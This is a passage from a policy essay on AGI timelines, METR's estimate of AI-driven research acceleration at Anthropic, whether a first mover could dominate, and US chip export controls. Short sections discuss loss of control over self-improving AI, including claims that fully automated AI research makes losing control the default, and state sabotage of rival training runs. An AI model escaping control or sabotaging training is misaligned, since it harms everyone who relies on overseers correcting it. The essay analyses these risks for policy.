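Less than three months later, on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of the project's forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

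Lifland and colleagues reached 2027 by several methods. Simple extrapolations of recent trends gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and one version of their full model gave February 2027. Most of these methods start from figures about a single company, Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Their previous model had also given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one they now think is happening. That was a good reason to change the model, but it is also a reason to be wary of the new one. They wrote the post quickly and warned that it might contain modelling errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the main conclusions.

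### METR's estimate

Their biggest piece of evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published five days earlier. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, hiring and AI use.

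METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that the estimate is based on an Anthropic index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025, that index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

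Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. A simple way to get that number is to take 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, which gives 2^0.8, or about 1.7.

A doubling may sound modest beside the claims that AI researchers make about their own productivity. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, explains why it isn't. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the overall rate to the help that each researcher must be getting:

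1. AI improves through better methods and through more computing power for training. If computing power grows at its old rate, better methods have to supply all the extra speed. For overall progress to double, progress in methods must run about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses 2 to 3, because the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.
2. Researchers find better methods by having ideas and then testing them on computers. If thinking and testing matter equally, making researchers four times as fast only doubles the rate of discovery, since the supply of computers for experiments hasn't changed. In general the boost to researchers must be the square of the boost to discovery, which gives 4 to 9 times.
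3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost has to keep growing merely to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough figure for the boost today is 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate a factor of about 12. Cotra's figure depends on crude assumptions, but it makes their estimate more believable. It also shows how much a shortage of computing power holds research back, because on these numbers a tenfold boost to researchers only doubles overall progress.

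Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold at the point where AI has doubled progress, and the company told investors that it might soon reach that point. Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

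### How far to trust it

METR's greatest difficulty is that it can't show most of its reasons. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR acknowledges that the public must therefore rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like.

There are some reasons to trust that judgement. METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, so the team probably wasn't looking for confirmation. On the other hand, METR admits that it could lose access in future if it criticizes a company's redactions. One member of the team had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, though a colleague without that conflict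 reviewed the member's work.

The public evidence alone supports a weaker conclusion. When METR included models from every developer, it found a speed-up of 1.4 times. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than its competitors do. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can see one jump, with the release of Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. The newer internal models make a lasting acceleration more convincing.

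Part of the speed-up may have nothing to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A single advance in method like this can raise the pace for a while without starting a cycle. METR accepts that other factors probably contributed to the acceleration of late 2025, though it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

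METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers told METR that they saw "signs of life". Anthropic's staff work much faster with AI, but the company is still some distance from being able to do without them.

### Why Google reported the opposite

A month before METR's report, Google DeepMind's safety assessment of its new model, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research as a whole. AI was automating parts of the work, but humans were still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) adds that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Scores on Google's internal measure of capability had risen steadily, and the new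 model scored above that trend. Google attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

The two companies' findings may be compatible. On Cotra's assumptions, if AI made Google's researchers twice as productive, they would make discoveries about 1.4 times as fast, and overall progress would be only 20% to 30% faster. A company could easily miss a change of that size in a year or two of test scores. Google might therefore be where Anthropic was some months earlier.

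Mantell and Stewart reported in October that Gemini 4 Argon had matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index and that Google was closer to the best models than at any time since February. If AI had already doubled Anthropic's pace but not Google's, Google should have been falling behind. Google's extra computing power could explain why it wasn't, and so could Anthropic's habit of keeping its strongest models in-house for a time. METR's figure could also be too high.

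Google has since sounded less sceptical. In late November its AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). A company has some reason to report little acceleration in a safety document, because a large speed-up would invite stricter precautions, and to claim more in an interview about its products. The October report is more careful than the interview, but neither gives outsiders the data.

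### Does faster research lead to AGI?

Someone can accept METR's estimate and still think AGI is far off, because the estimate concerns well-specified tasks. Concluding that AI will soon be able to do nearly everything requires a separate argument.

Patel gives one of the clearest arguments that AGI is near. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he said he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind because of AI's performance in mathematics. AI does best on problems whose answers a computer can check, and AI research has many of these. For example, a researcher can test a new training method by measuring whether the model predicts unseen text better, without needing a theory of why. Patel argues that if AI can do this work, the models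 it produces will be better at other things too, because general methods of learning tend to help across tasks.

Cindy Wu objected that choosing what to measure is most of the work. A model can score well on a bad test while learning little of value. Patel replied that some tests are hard to cheat, such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. His reply is reasonable for basic training but less convincing for skills like judging a business plan or running a negotiation, where people disagree about what a good result is. Checking an idea in AI research can also take a long and expensive training run, whereas a computer can check a finished proof cheaply.

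Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the cycle will go very far. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he and Kokotajlo disagree about what happens if AI improves its own methods while the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed. Kokotajlo thinks improvements will probably continue long enough to produce years of progress in months. Erdil sees too little evidence for that. He gives about a 20% chance that such rapid progress will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040.

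Other well-informed people fall between them. AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Such forecasts have reached the defence press. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, wrote in Defense One that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

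Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan object for a different reason. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organizations will determine how quickly it affects the world, because institutions change slowly. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and its abilities on open-ended tasks. They take automated AI research seriously but don't assume that it ends in superintelligence.

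Their point about institutions is strong for most of the economy. A hospital has to satisfy regulators, retrain staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes before it can hand work to a machine. An AI laboratory faces far fewer obstacles, since it can use a tool the same week it builds it, without anyone's permission. Slow institutions could therefore delay AI's effects on jobs and output by decades while hardly delaying automated AI research. The gap between kinds of tasks matters more for the timing claim, because it is a reason to doubt that AI that excels at research would soon excel at everything else.

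### The same word for different things

The best-known long forecast comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs with AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives 2050 as the experts' median year for AGI.

The panel's standard for AGI was demanding. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean analysis of AGI forecasts, the AI must outperform experts in the top 10% on 90% of non-physical tasks and cost no more than five times as much as a person. The institute asked how likely more than half of the panel was to agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it did. The answers therefore include any time the experts might take to agree.

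| Milestone | What AI must do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Be worth more to an AI company than all its human programmers | Kokotajlo, mid-2028; Lifland, mid-2030 (both early 2026) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Do AI research better than the best human team working without AI | AI Futures Project, 2027 |
| Better than top experts | Beat top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks | AI Futures Project, 35–65% before 2028 |
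| AGI, as LEAP defines it | Outperform experts in the top 10% on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost | LEAP experts, median 2050 |
| Full automation | Take over human work in general | Erdil, median 2040 |

Forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and of AGI in LEAP's sense in 2050 could both be right, because they describe different systems. The AI researcher needs to be superb at one occupation, in a company that would pay almost any price for it. AGI in LEAP's sense has to be excellent at law, accounting, design and many other kinds of work, and fairly cheap.

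Different definitions explain only part of the gap. The third milestone in the table requires more skill than LEAP's definition of AGI, and the AI Futures Project gives it roughly even odds of being reached before 2028. On comparable definitions, the two groups still differ by about two decades. They mostly disagree about how quickly AI would master everything else once it could do AI research.

LEAP's experts answered the survey between 20 April and 11 May 2026, before the autumn's results in mathematics and before METR's report. They had also been too cautious about mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040, and AI did so in less than a year. A new survey might well bring the median forward, though nobody can say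 how far.

Some AGI forecasts don't define the term. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, for example, ends its list of predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". Lee asks how anyone will score this prediction. Some people already believed at the end of 2025 that AGI had arrived, so at least some will probably agree that it came true.

### The forecasters' record

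In October 2026, Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts with about 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, it tended to take six to 18 months.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
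|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd expected faster progress than most people did, but still underestimated it on both tests. He had expected a gain from 2% to 4% to be followed by one from 10% to 12%, but in the pattern AI follows, the later gain is closer to 10% to 20%. He also couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the previous year's faster trend would last, so he guessed about halfway between the fast and slow trends.

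This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts that simply assume AI will slow down, but it is weaker evidence about AGI. Test scores and revenue are easy to measure, and companies work hard to raise them, whereas nobody has been able to score a forecast of AGI yet. Events have moved at only about 70% to 90% of the speed described in the *AI 2027* scenario. Todd thinks his own revenue forecast for the end of 2026, $225 billion, may prove too high.

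In January 2025, Amodei forecast that AI would probably surpass almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027. His forecast is a fair test of the claim that company leaders are only slightly early. 2026 is nearly over, and no public model fits that description. If Todd's rule of thumb held over longer periods, a development forecast for two years ahead could take up to six years, and one forecast for three years ahead could take up to nine. But the rule comes from short forecasts, so applying it to longer ones is guesswork.

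An earlier review, 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, found that every group of experts had moved its AGI forecasts earlier in recent years and that none was especially reliable. That still seems right. Repeated changes in the same direction suggest that forecasters were slow to learn from the evidence, and they may now be overcorrecting in response to a few months of spectacular results.

### How sure does Washington need to be?

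Farrell's summary of the timing claim, that AGI is "right around the corner", is stronger than the evidence supports, but a weaker claim can justify a policy. Suppose a measure such as restricting chip sales costs the country *C* over the next few years whether or not AGI arrives, and brings a benefit *B* only if AGI arrives in that time. The measure is worth taking if the probability of AGI in that time is greater than *C*/*B*.

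If the benefit would be ten times the cost, a 10% chance of AGI before 2030 is enough to justify the measure. Kokotajlo and Erdil would then both support it, even though Kokotajlo expects superintelligence next year and Erdil expects full automation in 2040. If the benefit would be only twice the cost, the chance has to be above 50%, and they would probably disagree. LEAP's median doesn't show whether the chance is high enough, since an expert whose median is 2050 might give AGI before 2030 a 2% chance or a 15% chance. The size of the benefit depends mainly on what a head start is worth, which is the subject of the winner claim.

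The timing claim relevant to policy is therefore that AGI has a substantial chance of arriving within a few years, and the evidence of late 2026 supports it. Even Erdil, one of the more sceptical of the forecasters who have looked closely at recent progress, gives AGI about a one in five chance of arriving before 2029. In 2025, a reasonable person could have put the chance low enough to ignore, but that is much harder to do now.

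The same estimate is also a reason for Washington to limit what it gives up. If the chance of AGI by 2029 is one in five, there is a four-in-five chance that the country will make those sacrifices without the expected benefit. Washington can loosen a chip rule later if AGI is slow to come, but it would find it much harder to win back an industry it had neglected in the meantime, which was Farrell's worry about renewable energy.

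Officials also need to watch for the point at which AI begins to do its own research. If they wait until most experts agree that AGI exists, they will probably have missed it. The best evidence on this is in the non-public part of METR's report. Mowshowitz, taking up a suggestion from the journalist Kelsey Piper, wants Congress to subpoena it. That would take little effort, and lawmakers would learn more about the timing claim from it than from another survey of experts.

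## Would the first country to build AGI win?

The first country to build AGI would probably gain a large advantage, but not necessarily a lasting one. To dominate the others, it would have to use its lead before they caught up, or keep them from catching up. A six-month lead would leave little time to act. A lasting advantage in compute could make the lead longer, so the claim that the first country would win is much stronger if the claim about chips is also true.

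### What would count as winning?

In The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo described a fear in Washington that China would reach AGI first and use it to gain "unspecified advantages". People who do specify the advantage usually mean a decisive strategic advantage. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* quotes the standard definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Someone has a decisive strategic advantage if their technology and other strengths are "sufficient to enable" them to dominate the world completely, whether or not they choose to. A country ten times richer than its rivals doesn't meet this standard if those rivals can still refuse its demands.

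*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military superiority. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals, for example by suddenly destroying their power grids with a cyberweapon, but their nuclear weapons would remain effective. A "strategic monopoly" would defeat the nuclear weapons too. Only a strategic monopoly is decisive in Bostrom's sense, so a country could be far ahead in AI and conventional weapons and still be unable to give orders to the Chinese or US government.

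*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* considers another route: whether the leader in AI could grow so much richer than everyone else that it dominated them without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. Aschenbrenner combines the two routes. In the *Situational Awareness* chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he suggests that economic growth might reach tens of percent a year, and that robot factories could then produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. He concedes that many frictions could slow this.

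Some analyses of the race assume that the first country to build AGI would win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the race, assumes that the second country to arrive gets a payoff of about zero. That assumption makes hurrying look attractive, but it also means the model can't be evidence for that claim.

### How a small lead could grow

The claim depends on four steps:

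1. AI does most of the work of AI research.
2. The leading country's AI progress speeds up.
3. The gap in ability grows, because the other countries are still working at the old pace.
4. The leader turns its better AI into wealth, weapons or control over others before they catch up.

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. They consider what would follow if these copies sped up progress only tenfold.

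Suppose the speed-up is smaller, and the United States is six months ahead of China when its AI becomes good enough to triple the pace of progress. In the six months China needs to reach the same point, the United States makes 18 months of progress, measured at the old pace, so its lead in ability grows from six months' worth to 18.

What happens next depends on how much China speeds up when it gets there. The table shows each country's progress beyond that point, measured by how many months the same progress would have taken at the old pace.

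| Time since the US sped up | United States | China, if it also triples its pace | China, if it reaches only 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 months | 54 | 36 | 18 |
| 30 months | 90 | 72 | 36 |

If China triples its pace too, the gap stays at 18 and China stays six months behind the United States. If a shortage of chips holds China to 1.5 times the old pace, the gap grows to 36 after another year and to 54 a year after that, and the lag grows from six months to 12 and then to 18.

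When both countries follow the same path at a steady pace, the gap in progress between them equals the pace multiplied by the lag. A tenfold speed-up would turn a six-month lag into a gap of five years of ordinary progress, but the leader would still have only six months to use it. If good ideas then ran out and the pace fell back to normal, the gap would shrink to six months of ordinary progress, because China would go through the same fast stretch half a year later.

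A leader can therefore win either by doing something decisive during a short lead or by keeping its rivals slower so that the lead lasts longer. Compute matters most for extending the lead, since a country with fewer chips would gain less from the same AI.

### How long would it take to win by growing?

RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) uses a model to explore when a lead would grow and when it would fade. The model has two blocs of countries, a leader and a follower, that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. In the model, better AI leads to wider use, which brings experience that improves the AI and income that buys more hardware. Imitation helps the follower catch up.

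One number matters more than the rest: the yearly rate at which the gap in AI quality widens or narrows by itself. At −0.2, the gap shrinks by about 18% a year. At 0.5, it grows by about 65%. Sytsma gets the upper value as follows:

- AI software has recently been doubling in efficiency about every six months, which is a growth rate of 1.4 a year in logarithmic terms.
- Automated research makes software progress four times as fast, an addition of three times the old rate.
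- Half of that progress matters for the overall quality of AI.
- A quarter of the leader's gain escapes imitation.

Multiplying these gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down. The 0.25 and 0.5 are simplifying assumptions. If the leader kept only a tenth of its gain, the result would be 0.21, and the gap would grow by about 23% a year.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with randomly chosen values. The follower caught up in about a fifth of them. The leader had at least 100 times the follower's income within 20 years in 39% to 62% of them, depending on the leader's head start and how quickly investment responded. These percentages depend on the range of values Sytsma chose, so they aren't probabilities. Sytsma drew the growth rate of the quality gap evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made the gap self-reinforcing from the start in more than 60% of the draws. Nearly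 all the hundredfold outcomes came from those draws.

The follower caught up in about the same share of simulations whether the head start lasted three months or two years, though a longer head start made extreme outcomes more common. Whether a lead grows therefore depends mostly on how much being ahead speeds up further progress and how quickly the advantage erodes. Even when AI improved itself, the leader took about ten years on average to become 100 times richer.

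Ten years is a long time compared with a six-month lag. A country that saw itself falling that far behind could form alliances, steal technology or start a war, none of which the model includes. But it would do better to act early. Sytsma tested a strong effort to deny the leader chips and hardware, beginning when the leader was already five times richer. This prevented the hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without self-improving AI but in only 12% of cases with it. Sytsma also assumes that AGI can replace all human labour, works reliably and stays under control. These assumptions all favour the leader.

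### Turning AI into power

*Superpowers and AGI*, a CNAS report by Jacob Stokes, makes the basic objection to the fourth step, which is that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", because a government would still have to apply it. The AI would need to do particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. Stokes thinks this will sometimes be unworkable.

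He names five mechanisms by which AGI could change the balance of power and considers limits to each. The mechanisms in the table are his, but the examples and limits are illustrations.

| Mechanism | Example | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth and productive capacity | AI runs companies and designs factories | Power stations and machines take years to build |
| Influence over the world's information | People everywhere get their news from one country's AI | Other governments can block it or promote their own |
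| New military capabilities | AI designs weapons and plans attacks | Armies have to make the weapons and learn to use them |
| Large-scale misalignment or loss of control | A country's AI damages its own infrastructure | The damage may spread to rivals as well |
| Downstream political effects | Mass unemployment brings down a government | A rival that adopts AI quickly faces the same unrest |

The last two mechanisms could leave the country that built AGI weaker than before. It would then be the first to suffer, while its rivals learned from watching.

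Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that political and military realities limit the value of AGI's two advantages over people, making smarter decisions and making faster ones. For example, an admiral with a perfect plan still needs ships in the right place. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a similar argument by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones. If robots remain clumsy, even a brilliant AI can't suddenly mass-produce these weapons.

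Cyberattacks are the main exception, because copying software costs almost nothing. A leading country trying to do something decisive within six months would have more success with cyberattacks than with shipbuilding.

### Is there a finish line?

Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, questions the idea that the first to finish the AI race wins a permanent advantage. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that the dangers of AI grow as it gets better at reasoning, acting alone and contributing to research, and that they don't begin at any single milestone. CNAS adds that AGI may not arrive as a distinct or observable event.

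Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this objection more precise. Suppose AI advances through numbered levels. AI at level 30 might easily defeat a rival at level 15, but that doesn't mean it could defeat a rival at level 29. If progress is continuous, no single level is decisive, and the leader has to be many levels ahead to win.

The claim that one country would win could hold even if nobody agreed that AGI had arrived. In the earlier example, the leader gains 12 extra months of progress over its rival in half a year. But the leader would find it hard to know when its lead was large enough. It might overestimate its lead and threaten a rival that could still fight back, or underestimate it and keep racing for no benefit.

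### Could the follower copy the leader?

A follower can avoid repeating the leader's work by reading published research, distilling the leader's models or stealing them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that people generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security. Keeping out a powerful government's best spies requires level five, which the companies are very unlikely to reach with a few months of quick fixes. CNAS advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China builds it first.

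Copying takes away less of the lead when progress is faster. If the pace of progress has tripled and a thief needs three months to steal a model and get it running, the leader will by then have made as much progress as it used to make in nine months. A company can also protect its best models from distillation by keeping them in-house, though this doesn't stop a spy from copying the files. AI may also improve security by finding weaknesses before attackers do.

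A country that stole a model would also need chips to run it. It might have the same AI researcher as the leader but be able to run only a fifth as many copies, with a fifth as many chips for their experiments. A follower short of both compute and methods would remain behind even after the theft, so theft would be most valuable to a country that had plenty of compute and lacked only the methods.

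### Four years with the only atomic bomb

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, but it did not come to rule the world. Stalin tightened his hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin during this monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that some people wanted to use the advantage while it lasted, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s, American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. In both cases the United States held back, and its rivals got the bomb.

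So a country can have a huge lead in the most powerful technology of its time and still be unable or unwilling to use it to control other countries. This is good evidence of how the United States behaved, but weaker evidence of how a dictatorship would behave.

Another important difference is that AGI, unlike an atomic bomb, would help to design its successors. If AGI tripled the pace of progress, a four-year monopoly would bring 12 years of progress at the old pace. But such a long monopoly is unlikely if the best Chinese models are only months behind.

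### Does it matter who invents it?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks people worry about the wrong thing when they ask which country will invent AGI first. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* studies general-purpose technologies, which eventually change how most industries work. Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) summarizes his conclusion that leadership depends less on breakthroughs than on spreading new technology through the economy.

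Britain's rise is one of Ding's main examples. In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he attributed it to the gradual spread of machine-making and mechanization across the whole British economy, rather than to cotton, the fast-growing new industry that histories of the Industrial Revolution often emphasize. Britain industrialized faster than the Netherlands and France because it adopted both on a larger scale.

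In an early 2026 interview, reposted as *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding predicted that a "diffusion marathon", in which countries work AI into their economies over decades, would decide the contest between the United States and China. If that process takes 30 years, a country that invents the technology six months late loses less than 2% of that time. A slightly better system for training engineers could easily make up for the delay.

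This isn't necessarily bad news for the United States. Ding told The Wire China that America is better than China at spreading important technologies. Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that 26.3% of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 15.4% of working-age Chinese, according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*. But China had more users in total, about 150 million compared with 58 million. The percentages matter more for productivity per worker, while the totals are a better guide to the size of the market.

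AGI might spread faster than steam engines or electricity did, because it could do some of the factory redesign and worker retraining that people had to do for those technologies. A country also may not need to change its whole economy to gain a decisive advantage. For example, its spy agency could use AI to break into foreign computers while most of its businesses still worked in the old way.

Ding's history is therefore strong evidence against a country winning through economic growth within a few months. It is much weaker evidence against a sudden military or cyber advantage, because only a few organizations would have to adopt AGI to gain one.

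### Would rivals let it happen?

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a country could reach a strategic monopoly without its rivals trying to stop it. The rivals would fear that the country might dominate them or lose control of an AI that threatened everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

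A rival would probably start with espionage. It could then secretly sabotage the project, for instance by interfering with training so that the model performed badly. If that failed, it could openly attack the computers that run a data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort it could fire missiles. Burying the data centre would be expensive, and construction might take three to five times as long. Hendrycks and colleagues think that this standoff exists by default, and that governments should make it safer by agreeing on inspections, making their likely responses clear and building data centres away from cities.

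Their argument is weakest on timing. In the earlier example, China would have six months to discover that American progress had tripled, decide that this was intolerable and act, but it might not notice anything unusual until later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better methods and chips don't depend on any one data centre, so sabotage would only delay advanced AI. Rendall and colleagues are also unsure whether cyberattacks would work.

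But a threat doesn't have to be certain to deter. CNAS recommends that Washington hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. If American planners would consider intervening, they should expect Chinese planners to consider doing the same to the United States.

Chip controls make this problem worse, because the compute advantage that could let the first country to build AGI win also makes sabotage more likely. A follower that falls further behind every year has more reason to attack early than one that expects to catch up in six months.

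Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle. To overcome a rival's arsenal, the leading country would have to destroy almost all of it at once or shoot down almost all of whatever remained. Suppose the rival has 600 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 95% of them. Thirty survive, and a missile defence that stopped 90% of those would still let three through. No government could fully test such an attack without starting a war. Rendall and colleagues report an argument by the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat AI-assisted attempts to find hidden weapons or block missiles. He thinks even superintelligence would struggle to overcome these countermeasures.

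His argument is convincing for foreseeable technology, but nobody can be sure it holds for weapons that only a superintelligence could invent. A paper published by OpenAI, based on interviews with senior national security leaders, found that uncertainty about AI's future allows "radically different, and often incompatible" pictures of international security. Nuclear deterrence also does little against a rival that simply grows richer, because a government can hardly make a credible threat of nuclear war to stop another country's economy from growing by 20% a year.

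### Could the winner lose control?

A country would gain a decisive strategic advantage from AGI only if it controlled the AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore argue that an intelligence explosion, usually cited as a reason the leader would win, could also stop it from winning. It would widen the gap between the leader and its rivals, but it would also make losing control of the AI more likely.

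Hendrycks and colleagues went further in 2025, writing that if people let AI take over all AI research at full speed, losing control would be "highly likely and the default", even with the best safeguards then available. They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of 10% or more because losing to a rival seemed worse. By contrast, they note, when some Manhattan Project scientists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million.

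Their prediction is a judgement, and researchers disagree widely about it. But the problem is most serious for a country that hopes to win while it has a short lead, because it would have to trust its newest AI with weapons or cyberattacks within months of building it, when it knew least about how that AI behaved.

### A test case from cryptography

In December 2026, AI produced a real lead in an ability clearly useful to spies and armies. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government promptly and were withholding their methods. The weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers.

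Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged organizations to speed up their switch to stronger encryption (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). Eight large technology companies supported the call. The NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", but cryptocurrencies fell sharply.

Anyone who can break widely used encryption may be able to read secret messages, impersonate trusted websites or get into protected systems. The public doesn't know how much of this the new discoveries allow, because the companies haven't named the algorithms or said how much computing power an attack would take. They also haven't said whether any intelligence agency had used the weaknesses. They restricted access to the findings, consulted the government on what to disclose, and moved up the switch to new encryption in their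 own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

They had been more open in July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an improved attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and another on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

Some of this counts against the claim that the first country to build AGI would win. Two companies made discoveries of this kind independently, so neither had a monopoly even within the United States, and both warned that "American labs are not the only research labs". The United States also couldn't protect itself in secret, because officials had to warn the public to get thousands of organizations to change their encryption. China could learn from that warning that there was something to find, and it then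 had a reason to change its own encryption, which would reduce any American advantage in code-breaking.

But the case also shows how a short lead could be enough. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew exactly what was wrong, expected to need until 2027 to finish replacing their encryption, and most organizations will probably take longer. A government that had found the weaknesses first and kept quiet might have had years to exploit them. Slow adoption usually limits a leader, but here it would have helped the attacker by delaying its targets' switch to new encryption. Any messages the attacker had already recorded would stay vulnerable after the switch.

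Even then, reading a rival's messages doesn't give a country control over that rival. The Allies read many German messages in the Second World War and still had to invade. Washington was also lucky that cryptographers had already published replacement standards that don't share these weaknesses. If AI had instead found a way to track submarines, the countries that depend on them might have had no replacement ready.

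## What do the chip export controls forbid?

US export controls forbid companies from sending China the most powerful AI chips, or the machines for making them, without a government licence. Since November 2026 they have also limited how much computing power Chinese companies can rent from data centres in other countries. These rules are Washington's main way of trying to keep far more compute than its rivals, which would make a US lead in AI more likely to last.

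Companies can export a chip that needs a licence if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs the controls, approves the sale. BIS reviews some applications with a presumption of denial, which means it refuses nearly all of them. It reviews others case by case and may approve sales that meet its conditions. The US government can therefore allow or stop sales of a chip without changing the list of goods that need a licence.

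### The firms at the chokepoints

China could get advanced chips by buying them or by making them, so the controls cover both finished chips and chipmaking machines. A few firms dominate each step.

| Step | Main firms | Home country |
|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia, AMD | United States |
| Manufacturing them | TSMC, Samsung | Taiwan, South Korea |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
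| Machines that print circuits | ASML | Netherlands |
| Other chipmaking machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |

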